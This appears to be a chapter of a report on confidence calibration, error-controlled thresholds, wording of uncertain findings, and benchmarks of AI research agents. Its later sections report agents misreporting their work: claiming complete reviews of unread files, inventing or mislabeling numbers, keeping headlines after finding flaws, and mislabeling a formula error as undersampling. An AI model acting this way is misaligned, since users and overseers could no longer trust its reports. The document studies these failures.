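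### How well models judge their own ability

Newer models are still overconfident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated.

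| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities were far too high. They implied about 54 solutions, and the model found 9. They still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 24% of the problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7% of the rest. The ranking result is uncertain because the model solved so few problems, and some of those were closely related.

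The model often became confident after reducing a problem to a simpler one that it then couldn't solve. A research agent could similarly mistake a promising analysis plan for a result. But these numbers are forecasts made before the work, whereas Chow's rule requires the probability that a finished conclusion is right. The reviews that Kaddour and colleagues studied are closer to that.

Overconfidence also appears on more routine tasks. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) let models choose between attempting a math question and passing it to a stronger system. Every model they tested, including those from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to attempt more questions than it could solve. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller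 Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the overestimates were 15 and 41 points.

Experience only partly corrects models' overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After eight contracts, every model still overestimated its chances. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as they went on, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

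In Moon's experiment, by contrast, small models barely responded to the stated threshold. A developer may therefore have to correct both the agent's confidence score and how the agent uses it.

### Fitting a threshold on cases with known answers

A developer can control an agent's error rate even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated. This takes a score that ranks conclusions reasonably well and a set of calibration cases, meaning past questions whose answers are known. Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of accepted conclusions to be wrong, and wants to be 95% sure of meeting that limit. The procedure is:

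1. Choose some candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run the agent on the calibration cases, and record each score and whether the conclusion was right.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted conclusions and the wrong ones among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there isn't one, report that the agent cannot meet the limit with this score and these cases.

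The bound is needed because an agent can have a low error rate on the calibration cases by luck. If *e* of *n* accepted conclusions are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate *b* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *γ*, summing over *j* from 0 to *e*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *n* conclusions. If the true error rate were *b*, the agent would make *e* or fewer errors with probability *γ*. As in the Bonferroni correction, the developer divides the allowed 5% between the thresholds. With five thresholds, *γ* is 1%. Here is an invented example with 1,000 calibration cases:

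| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 4.3% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 24 | 4% | 6.3% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 64 | 8% | 10.5% |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 17.8% |

The developer should choose a threshold of 0.90, so the agent will make claims in about 40% of cases. At 0.80 the observed error rate is also under 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be above it. Verifying that the agent meets a strict error limit requires many cases. Even with one candidate threshold and no errors, the developer needs 59 accepted conclusions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

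*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced a version of this procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. This version sorts the calibration cases by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the bound is within the limit, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. With 1,000 cases this takes ten tries, so each try gets a tenth of the allowed probability of failure. For a network that labels photographs, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

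Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the idea to language models. Their method, confidence-interval-based calibration (CIC), follows the five steps above. They tested it on seven small open models, using the variation in meaning among ten sampled answers as the score. They split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are the averages for trivia questions with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

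| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Coverage at 10% limit | Error rate at 10% limit | Coverage at 5% limit | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 52% | 8.6% | 24% | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 83% | 9.1% | 39% | 4 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 93% | 9.2% | 67% | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 57% | 8.6% | 30% | 99 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 94% | 9.0% | 72% | 0 |
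| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 89% | 9.0% | 57% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | Almost 100% | 8.8% | 62% | 0 |

All seven models kept their average error rate under the 10% limit, and most still answered over 80% of the questions. The 5% limit was much more restrictive. With Hoeffding's bound, which is simpler but looser, six of the seven models had no valid threshold at 5% in any split. The average error rate also slightly exceeded 5% in two cases where few splits had a valid threshold: 5.7% for Vicuna-7B on trivia (one split) and 5.5% for Vicuna-13B on commonsense questions (14 splits).

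The experiments don't quite match the proof. The proof requires candidate thresholds chosen in advance and divides the allowed probability of failure between them. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and didn't divide the probability. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their algorithm continues. The results are encouraging, but the formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover them. A developer who wants the guarantee should use the version in the proof.

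The guarantee also depends on how the developer marks answers. In the trivia test, an answer counted as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer. If some wrong answers counted as right, the true error rate was higher than the table shows.

### When new questions differ from the calibration cases

Both methods assume that new questions and calibration cases are drawn at random from the same pool. They also assume that the agent stays the same, so the developer should refit the threshold if the provider updates the model. When Althoubi fitted a confidence formula to Gemma 3 models and used it on Olmo 3 models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 points, compared with 10 for a formula fitted to Olmo 3. The ranking by confidence transferred much better between the models.

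Open research questions often break the first assumption. A developer can calibrate only on questions with known answers, which tend to be easier and better documented than open questions that existing methods have not settled. Some of the known answers may also be in the model's training data. Suppose an agent's accepted conclusions are wrong 2% of the time on familiar questions and 30% of the time on new kinds of question. If a quarter of the accepted conclusions are about new kinds of question, 9% will be wrong overall, even though the developer correctly calculated a bound of 4.3% from familiar questions.

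Research questions also come in related groups, but the bound treats each case as independent. An agent that misunderstands one dataset may draw 20 wrong conclusions from it, so a calibration set with 1,000 questions about ten datasets contains much less information than 1,000 independent questions would.

The best calibration cases are questions from the same field that the same agent analyzed before anyone knew the answer and that later work has settled. These are still probably easier than the questions that remain open. If there are too few such cases, a developer can use the score to decide which conclusions to check first, but should not present it as the probability that a conclusion is right. For example, the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested gave nine problems at least an 80% chance and solved three of them. Those nine were a sensible place to start, but the scores were too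 high to use as probabilities.

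## Wording a weak conclusion and an inconclusive report

An agent that has reached a verdict has to word it so that someone who reads only the last paragraph draws the right conclusion. This is hardest when the result is borderline.

### One result, two honest reports

Suppose the company in the email example sends reminders to 1,000 customers and none to another 1,000. Of the customers who get a reminder, 126 respond, compared with 100 of the others, a rise of 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 5.4 points and the 90% interval from 0.3 to 4.9. If the company decided beforehand to accept a 5% risk of claiming that useless reminders help, it should use the 90% interval, which lies above zero and supports a weak conclusion. If it decided on 2.5%, it should use the 95% interval, which includes zero, so the result is inconclusive.

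A weak conclusion has to name the favored answer, its size and uncertainty, and what could overturn it:

> Reminders probably raise the response rate, but perhaps not by enough to justify sending them. The rate was 12.6% with a reminder and 10% without, a rise of 2.6 points (90% interval 0.3 to 4.9). With three fewer responses in the reminder group, the interval would have included zero. The result comes from one survey, and I ran only the planned analysis.

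An inconclusive report has to say what the agent tried, what the data rule out, why they don't settle the question, and what would:

> This test does not settle whether reminders raise the response rate. I compared 1,000 customers who got a reminder with 1,000 who did not, as planned, and the analysis ran without errors. The best estimate is a rise of 2.6 points, but the data fit anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 5.4 (95% interval). That range excludes a rise of 6 points but includes both zero and the 2-point rise that would make reminders worth sending. A new test with 4,000 customers in each group would detect a 2-point rise about four times in five.

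Both reports give the estimate and an interval, so a reader with a different standard can reach a different verdict from either one.

The sentence about what would settle the question is the easiest to get wrong. Testing 4,000 customers per group should show whether reminders have any effect, but showing that they add more than 2 points takes far more customers. If the true rise is 2.6 points, the company would need about 21,000 per group for a 50% chance of an interval wholly above 2. An agent that asks only for "a larger sample" leaves out this difference, and the company may pay for a second test that is also inconclusive.

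### Three ways to get it wrong

Here is a hedge that leaves the headline claim standing:

> Reminders boost survey response by 26%, although further research may be warranted.

The 26% is correct as a relative increase (from 10% to 12.6%), but it makes the effect sound much bigger than 2.6 percentage points. The hedge is about future research and doesn't weaken the claim. Anyone who quotes only the first half of the sentence will present the conclusion as supported when the data don't justify it. "Probably" needs to be next to "raise", where it is hard to cut.

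A bare verdict can hide a useful bound:

> The effect of reminders was inconclusive (*p* = 0.07).

Suppose the company is also considering a paid reminder service that is worth buying only if it raises responses by at least 6 points. If that service works about as well as the reminders in the test, the data are already a reason not to buy it. The reader can't know this, because the agent left out the interval.

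The third bad version is a list of caveats that commits to nothing:

> Reminders may or may not affect response rates. These findings should be interpreted with caution given the sample size, possible seasonal effects, non-response bias and the limitations of email tracking.

No result could prove this wrong. Some of the caveats may be real problems, but the agent doesn't say which ones matter, or how far and in which direction they would move the estimate. The interval already accounts for sample size. Seasonal effects can't explain a difference between two groups that got the survey in the same week, though they do limit how far the result applies to other months. A caveat is worth including if the agent can say what it would change.

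### How readers take hedged wording

Words like "probably" mean different things to different people, even when those people chose the words together. In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (*Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

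Defining probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on these terms in sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers departed from the scale even when they had it in front of them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, and found that people generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the scale. An agent should therefore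 put the number in the sentence and not rely on a glossary.

Hedges can also push readers toward or away from a choice, apart from the probability they convey. *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) described a migraine treatment either as having "some possibility" of helping or as "quite uncertain" to help. People assigned the two phrases nearly the same probability, around 30%, but most who read the first would recommend the treatment, compared with about a third who read the second. The two reports on reminders differ in the same way, since one opens with what is probably true and the other with what is unsettled. An agent could therefore steer the company by choosing the opening, even if every number were accurate, which is another reason to set the rule for each verdict in advance.

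When authors of medical trial reports can choose their wording after seeing a nonsignificant main result, they often make the treatment look better than that result justifies, for example by dwelling on a secondary outcome that did reach significance. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*, examined 72 reports of trials whose main outcome was not significant and found this kind of "spin" in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts.

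The wording has some effect on experts. In the SPIIN trial (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial's abstract either with its spin or rewritten without it. The clinicians rated how beneficial the treatment was on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 3.6 with the spin and 2.9 without it. The gap is modest, and an abstract is only part of a paper, but someone who delegates a study to an agent may also read only a summary.

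None of these studies measured how much harm a hedge prevents. An agent would need that figure to know whether weak claims are worth making at all under the earlier cost example. But given the studies' results, it is risky to assume that readers will discount a claim by the amount the writer intended.

### A vocabulary that separates size from certainty

GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Raters lower it if the trials are at risk of bias, have conflicting results, studied a different population or outcome from the one in question, or gave imprecise estimates, or if unfavorable results probably went unpublished. The certainty rating is separate from the size of the effect and the strength of any recommendation. For example, a panel may strongly recommend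 a treatment on weak evidence if patients would otherwise die.

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, suggest standard wording for each combination of size and certainty. Adapted to the email example, and leaving out the finer grades of size, it looks like this:

| Certainty | If the estimate is a worthwhile rise | If the estimate is near zero |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reminders raise the response rate | Reminders make little or no difference |
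| Moderate | Reminders probably raise the response rate | Reminders probably make little or no difference |
| Low | Reminders may raise the response rate | Reminders may make little or no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

This scheme makes it hard to confuse weak evidence with a null result. Writers need good evidence to say "little or no difference" without a hedge, just as they do to say "raise". In the bottom row, the wording is the same whatever the estimate, so a writer can't use a promising number to make up for very poor evidence.

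The wording in the low row is the weakest because "may raise" still points readers toward a benefit, even though GRADE defines low certainty to mean that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate. Teigen and Brun's experiment suggests that many readers will lean toward that benefit. Raters also have to judge how far each problem should lower the rating. An agent that borrows these phrases should add the interval and name the reason for the downgrade, so that readers know whether the question needs more data (for imprecision) or a better study (for bias). Some forensic scientists would replace verbal categories with a likelihood ratio.

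### Answering, qualifying and refusing

GRADE's labels describe how good the evidence is. An agent also has to say which part of the question it has answered, and one benchmark provides useful categories for this. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, built 400 tasks from public records of four American cities, mostly residents' requests for city services, combined with weather, boundary and population data. Each task calls for one of three kinds of response:

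- A direct answer, where the records support the claim as asked (122 tasks).
- A qualified answer, which gives the supported calculation and states what it does not show (254 tasks). In one task, the agent has to find the San Francisco districts where water and sewer requests changed most, without attributing the changes to a cause.
- A refusal that identifies the missing category or level of detail and offers the finest alternative the data support (24 tasks). If someone asked for hourly counts and the files held only daily ones, the agent would say so and give the daily counts.

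The scoring discourages empty caution. An agent gets credit for a qualification only after doing the supporting calculation, and if it refuses a task, it has to name a real gap and supply the alternative. A program that refuses every task scores 0.10 out of 1.

Scores were low across the board. With an ordinary agent setup, GPT-5.6-terra averaged 0.54, Kimi-K2.7-Code 0.38 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.34, and the other six models scored below 0.3. For two of those six, Wu, Liang and colleagues broke the scores down by kind of response:

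| Kind of response | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4 Fast Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qualified answer | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Giving the agents a structured memory, which records the source, place and period of every finding, raised the scores for qualified conclusions to 0.39 and 0.32. DeepSeek's score for refusals barely changed, and Grok's fell to 0.02. Recording what each number covers apparently helps an agent limit a claim, but not explain why it can't make one.

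The refusal scores come from only 24 tasks and combine several abilities. An agent could score low by answering when it should have refused, or by refusing correctly but offering no alternative. The tasks are also easier to classify than real questions, because their wording is so regular that the question alone perfectly predicts the kind of response. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would recognize an unsupported request in ordinary wording.

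CivicBench has no category for an inconclusive report. Its refusals are for records that lack something, and its qualified answers are for claims that go beyond what a sound calculation supports. Neither category fits a case where the data are the right kind but there are too few of them.

### Too little data, a wrong calculation or no calculation

A second benchmark, *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), includes that case and separates it from two others that agents often wrongly present as the same. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* had agents carry out a complete simulation study of three battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry lithium ions between a battery's electrodes. Each agent built virtual samples of about 50,000 atoms, simulated their motion for up to 100 nanoseconds per electrolyte, and calculated properties such as viscosity and conductivity.

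When a required result falls short, the evaluation assigns it to one of three states. If the agent never produced the result, it should do the missing analysis. If it used a wrong formula or faulty code, it should correct the error and recalculate. The agent is justified in calling the result inconclusive only in the third state, where the method is valid but the simulation was too short, so running it for longer might help.

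The eight agents ran on six models, two of which were tested with both coding tools, Codex and OpenCode. All eight produced valid simulations of all three liquids, but none completed a study that met every requirement.

| Agent | Main problem | Noticed it | Classified it correctly | Final claim matched the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol (Codex) | Too little sampling | Yes | Yes | No |
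| GPT-5.6-Luna (Codex) | Missing analyses | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Codex) | Missing result, replaced by a different quantity | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Codex) | Numerical error | Partly | No | No |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (OpenCode) | Missing analyses | Yes | No | Partly |
| GLM-5.2 (OpenCode) | Missing result, replaced by a different quantity | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax-M3 (OpenCode) | Missing analyses | Yes | Yes | No |
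| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (OpenCode) | Wrong formula | No | No | No |

Three of the agents blamed limited sampling for problems it hadn't caused. Both Luna agents attributed missing analyses to sampling limits when they had never delivered those analyses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in OpenCode, combined two incompatible conventions for electric charge when it calculated how much of the current the lithium ions carry. It then labeled two of the three wrong values "insufficiently sampled" and the third "converged". A reader who believed those labels might run a longer simulation, which would reduce the statistical error but leave the charge mistake uncorrected.

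MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6-Sol both correctly identified problems in their analyses but still declared their studies valid. MiniMax-M3 listed four kinds of required analysis as unfinished, yet also called its study clean. GPT-5.6-Sol reported that some of its results had too little sampling, then stopped with about 91 of its 100 nanoseconds of simulation time unused for each liquid. It did much the same in two further runs. One of them gave an estimate of lithium diffusion 11.6 times as high as the first run's, so these short simulations had done little to establish the true value.

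The instructions offered "partial" as an outcome, so these agents were not forced to choose a wrong label. The evidence is limited to one research task and mostly one run per agent. Wu, Niu and colleagues also refined some of their criteria after the runs and did not measure how well reviewers agreed. But the contradiction in MiniMax-M3's output doesn't depend on fine judgments, because the unfinished items and the clean verdict appear in the same record.

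A developer could prevent that kind of contradiction with ordinary code. The agent records a state for each required result, and the code withholds the label "complete" unless every state is acceptable. This check wouldn't catch DeepSeek-V4-Flash's wrong formula, because the agent had recorded the wrong state.

### What developers ask of their models

AI developers' published guidelines for model behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, also address some of these issues. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This covers an agent's account of its own work as well as its claims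 about the world. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on. An earlier update, in August, added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

An older version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addressed the choice between verdicts more directly. It ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The penalties in the earlier example of weak claims (0, 1, 2, 4 and 10) follow the same order. But the ranking doesn't determine how sure an agent should be before making a strong claim. Raising the last penalty from 10 to 100 would leave the ranking unchanged but raise that threshold from about 86% to about 99%.

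Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than they have. It counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, as a breach of honesty, which would cover some lists of caveats. Its standards for professional work include honesty about what Claude did and did not do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. It also allows Claude to simply report that it sees no way to do a task as specified. The constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models, and the company notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

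Models don't always do what these documents intend. The documents clearly rule out a verdict like MiniMax-M3's for their own developers' models, yet GPT-5.6-Sol did something similar. They are much less helpful for a borderline result. Both reports on the reminders are truthful about what the agent did and how uncertain it is, so honesty alone isn't enough to choose between them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a related complaint about the October revision, that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases.

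The Model Spec lets developers and users direct a model's work within OpenAI's limits, so the person who commissions an analysis can supply the missing rule. For the reminder test, that person could give the model the three-outcome rule described earlier and tell it to report the interval whatever the verdict.

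## How AI research agents overclaim

Guidelines that ask models to be honest have not stopped research agents from claiming more than their work supports. The 100-task test by Fei and colleagues contains examples of three different failures:

- An agent draws a conclusion that goes beyond a real experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two image detectors that scored 0.015 and 0.15, where a usable one would score well above 0.5. It reported a 9.8-fold improvement.
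- An agent reports work it never did. In a study of two historical texts about heredity, the same model described checking its results against a catalog of 44 passages. Its code contains no such catalog.
- An agent finds a serious flaw in its own work and keeps the headline anyway, as in the energy forecast described below.

A careful reader who sees the two detector scores can tell that both are poor. Readers can discover the missing catalog only by opening the agent's files, and a language model that graded the run without opening them gave it full marks. When an agent finds a flaw itself, it usually writes the flaw down somewhere, but a reader who stops at the abstract will miss it.

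### How often a judging agent finds these failures

For each task, Fei and colleagues gave the agents the background to a published paper and the question it addressed, but withheld the findings. Of the 100 tasks, 70 were open-ended and 30 had a measurable target. Eight agents attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs. Their models ranged from GPT-5 mini to Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have since replaced them.

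A judging agent running on Claude Opus 5 then went through the logs, code, data and report of each run and sorted the faults it found into 45 patterns. These are the patterns closest to overclaiming:

| Pattern | Share of all runs | Range across the eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a serious flaw in self-review but doesn't fix it | 82.5% | 60–92% |
| Exaggerates findings and conceals negative results | 78.1% | 69–88% |
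| Draws a conclusion that the results don't support | 77.5% | 72–81% |
| Describes a method that differs from the code | 72.1% | 54–87% |
| Makes claims that nobody can trace to a run | 60.5% | 46–77% |
| Invents results | 15.6% | 3–36% |

The stronger models rarely invented results. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 3 of its 100 runs, but it exaggerated its findings in 86. All eight agents drew conclusions their results didn't support at nearly the same rate, but their rates of untraceable claims and mismatched methods varied a lot. The choice of model therefore probably matters more than Fei and colleagues suggest when they conclude that unsupported claims appear at nearly the same rate in all eight.

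These percentages depend on the judging agent's accuracy. The agent had to point to evidence for every fault, such as a line in a log, and could rerun small calculations. Three experts labeled 50 of the runs by hand. They confirmed 85% of the patterns the agent flagged in those runs, and the agent found 81% of the patterns they flagged. Reading the files helped, since the agent's overall agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a language model that read only the transcript.

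But the experts had refined the categories on the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs could be lower. Fei and colleagues also don't report agreement for each pattern, so the error in the 78.1% and 82.5% figures is unknown. An automatic check normally rejected any analysis in which the judging agent listed fewer than 28 problems, and the next attempt had to list at least five more. Because this minimum applied to good and bad runs alike, the agent probably included some minor problems. The average run ended up with about 16 of the 45 patterns.

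The categories are also broad. Fei and colleagues give the detector run as an example of exaggerating findings while concealing negative results, but the agent had written in its results file that both scores were low, so it played down the bad result without hiding it completely. The judging agent provides strong evidence that a particular report contradicts a file, but much weaker evidence of how many reports would seriously mislead someone.

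### A known flaw under an unchanged headline

In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. The agent used real data, split them correctly by date and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower.

The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained about 8% of the variation in energy use, while the agent noted that such networks typically explain over 60%. In its self-review, the agent wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a forecast that just repeats the last reading, but it did neither and left the 22.4% at the top of the abstract.

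The network did not train properly, so the run did not fairly test the question, and data from more buildings would not have helped. Even calling the result inconclusive would have overstated it. An accurate report would have opened with the training failure.

The task instructions partly explain why this pattern was so common. They told agents to write the report, then reread it as a skeptical reviewer and name its weakest point, but they didn't tell agents to revise it afterward. An agent that followed these steps would always end with a criticism and an unrevised report, although not every criticism is serious enough to count. The instructions also asked for a one-sentence finding that "resolves the open question", which pushed agents toward an answer. Agents could still have reported that the question remained open, since the instructions told them to hedge if the evidence was weak.

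Given the 82.5% figure, a developer who adds a self-review step can't assume that the agent will act on what the review finds.

### Reports of work never done

An agent's log records every command and its output, so whether the agent opened a file is much less open to interpretation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. All the files for each job fit within every model's context window. The prompts asked agents to explain what their review had covered.

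The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw a single line found only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns below show what the agents told the user in those incomplete runs.

| Model | Looked at every file | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
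| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
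| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence about skipped files as misleading. By that definition, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs misled the user, depending on the model. Counting only explicit false claims would change the models' ranking and make Grok 4.6 look best by a wide margin, even though it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped.

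Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in files that some agents left unread. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but a reader would have known not to rely on their reviews.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so the 67.9% is not a general rate for file reviews. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. How agents report skipped work is more informative, because admitting a gap is easy however hard the job is.

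*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write full papers on 15 open problems. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own work and listed what a good paper would have to contain. The agents could read these requirements in advance, including integrity rules. For example, every number in the paper had to match an entry in the logs. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to improve unfinished work.

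None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 broke at least one integrity rule. The table gives the number of papers out of 15 for each agent.

| Agent | Passed every integrity rule | Claimed work that was never done | Numbers contradicted the evidence | Misleading comparison or conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
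| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 3 |

A paper failed if it broke even one rule. The six agents that scored zero would still have scored zero if papers had needed to pass only 90% of the rules.

A false claim of completed work can start as an ordinary mistake. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that used the script's list instead of the plan. The check showed that all 41 scheduled runs were done, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews even though four planned experiments were missing.

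*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were mislabeled rather than fabricated. They existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one given in the paper. This is still serious, since the reader gets a wrong number either way. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of these mislabeled numbers, so it also has to check which run produced the number.

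Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that certifies claims as traceable. People agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too. A developer can use it to clear claims, but a claim it doesn't certify isn't necessarily false.

They also tested the original grading, which GPT-6 Astra had done for every paper, including its own. A second judge from another company regraded 30 papers and ranked the developers in the same order, but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore looks more reliable than the total of 114.

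All of this depends on having the agent's files. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied hidden pitfalls in two AI scientist systems, using a set of papers, half of which had methodological faults. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when they also had the code and logs.

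### Conclusions that outrun the experiment

Lee and colleagues' judge found a misleading comparison or conclusion in 21 of 135 papers (16%), while Fei and colleagues' judge found exaggeration in 78.1% of runs. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from the judges using different thresholds. Whether an experiment supports a conclusion is a matter of degree, and expert graders can help assess it.

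Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agent's papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents mistook an inconclusive result for a null result. They tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. One agent looked inside a model that makes predictions from tables for signs that new data differ from the data the model started with. The agent tried a few signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no usable signal existed. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent had made the same objection in its own final review, writing that a null result for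 "six hand-designed statistics" does not show there is no advantage. Neither agent used even half of its budget, so both could have collected much more evidence.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in much the same way.

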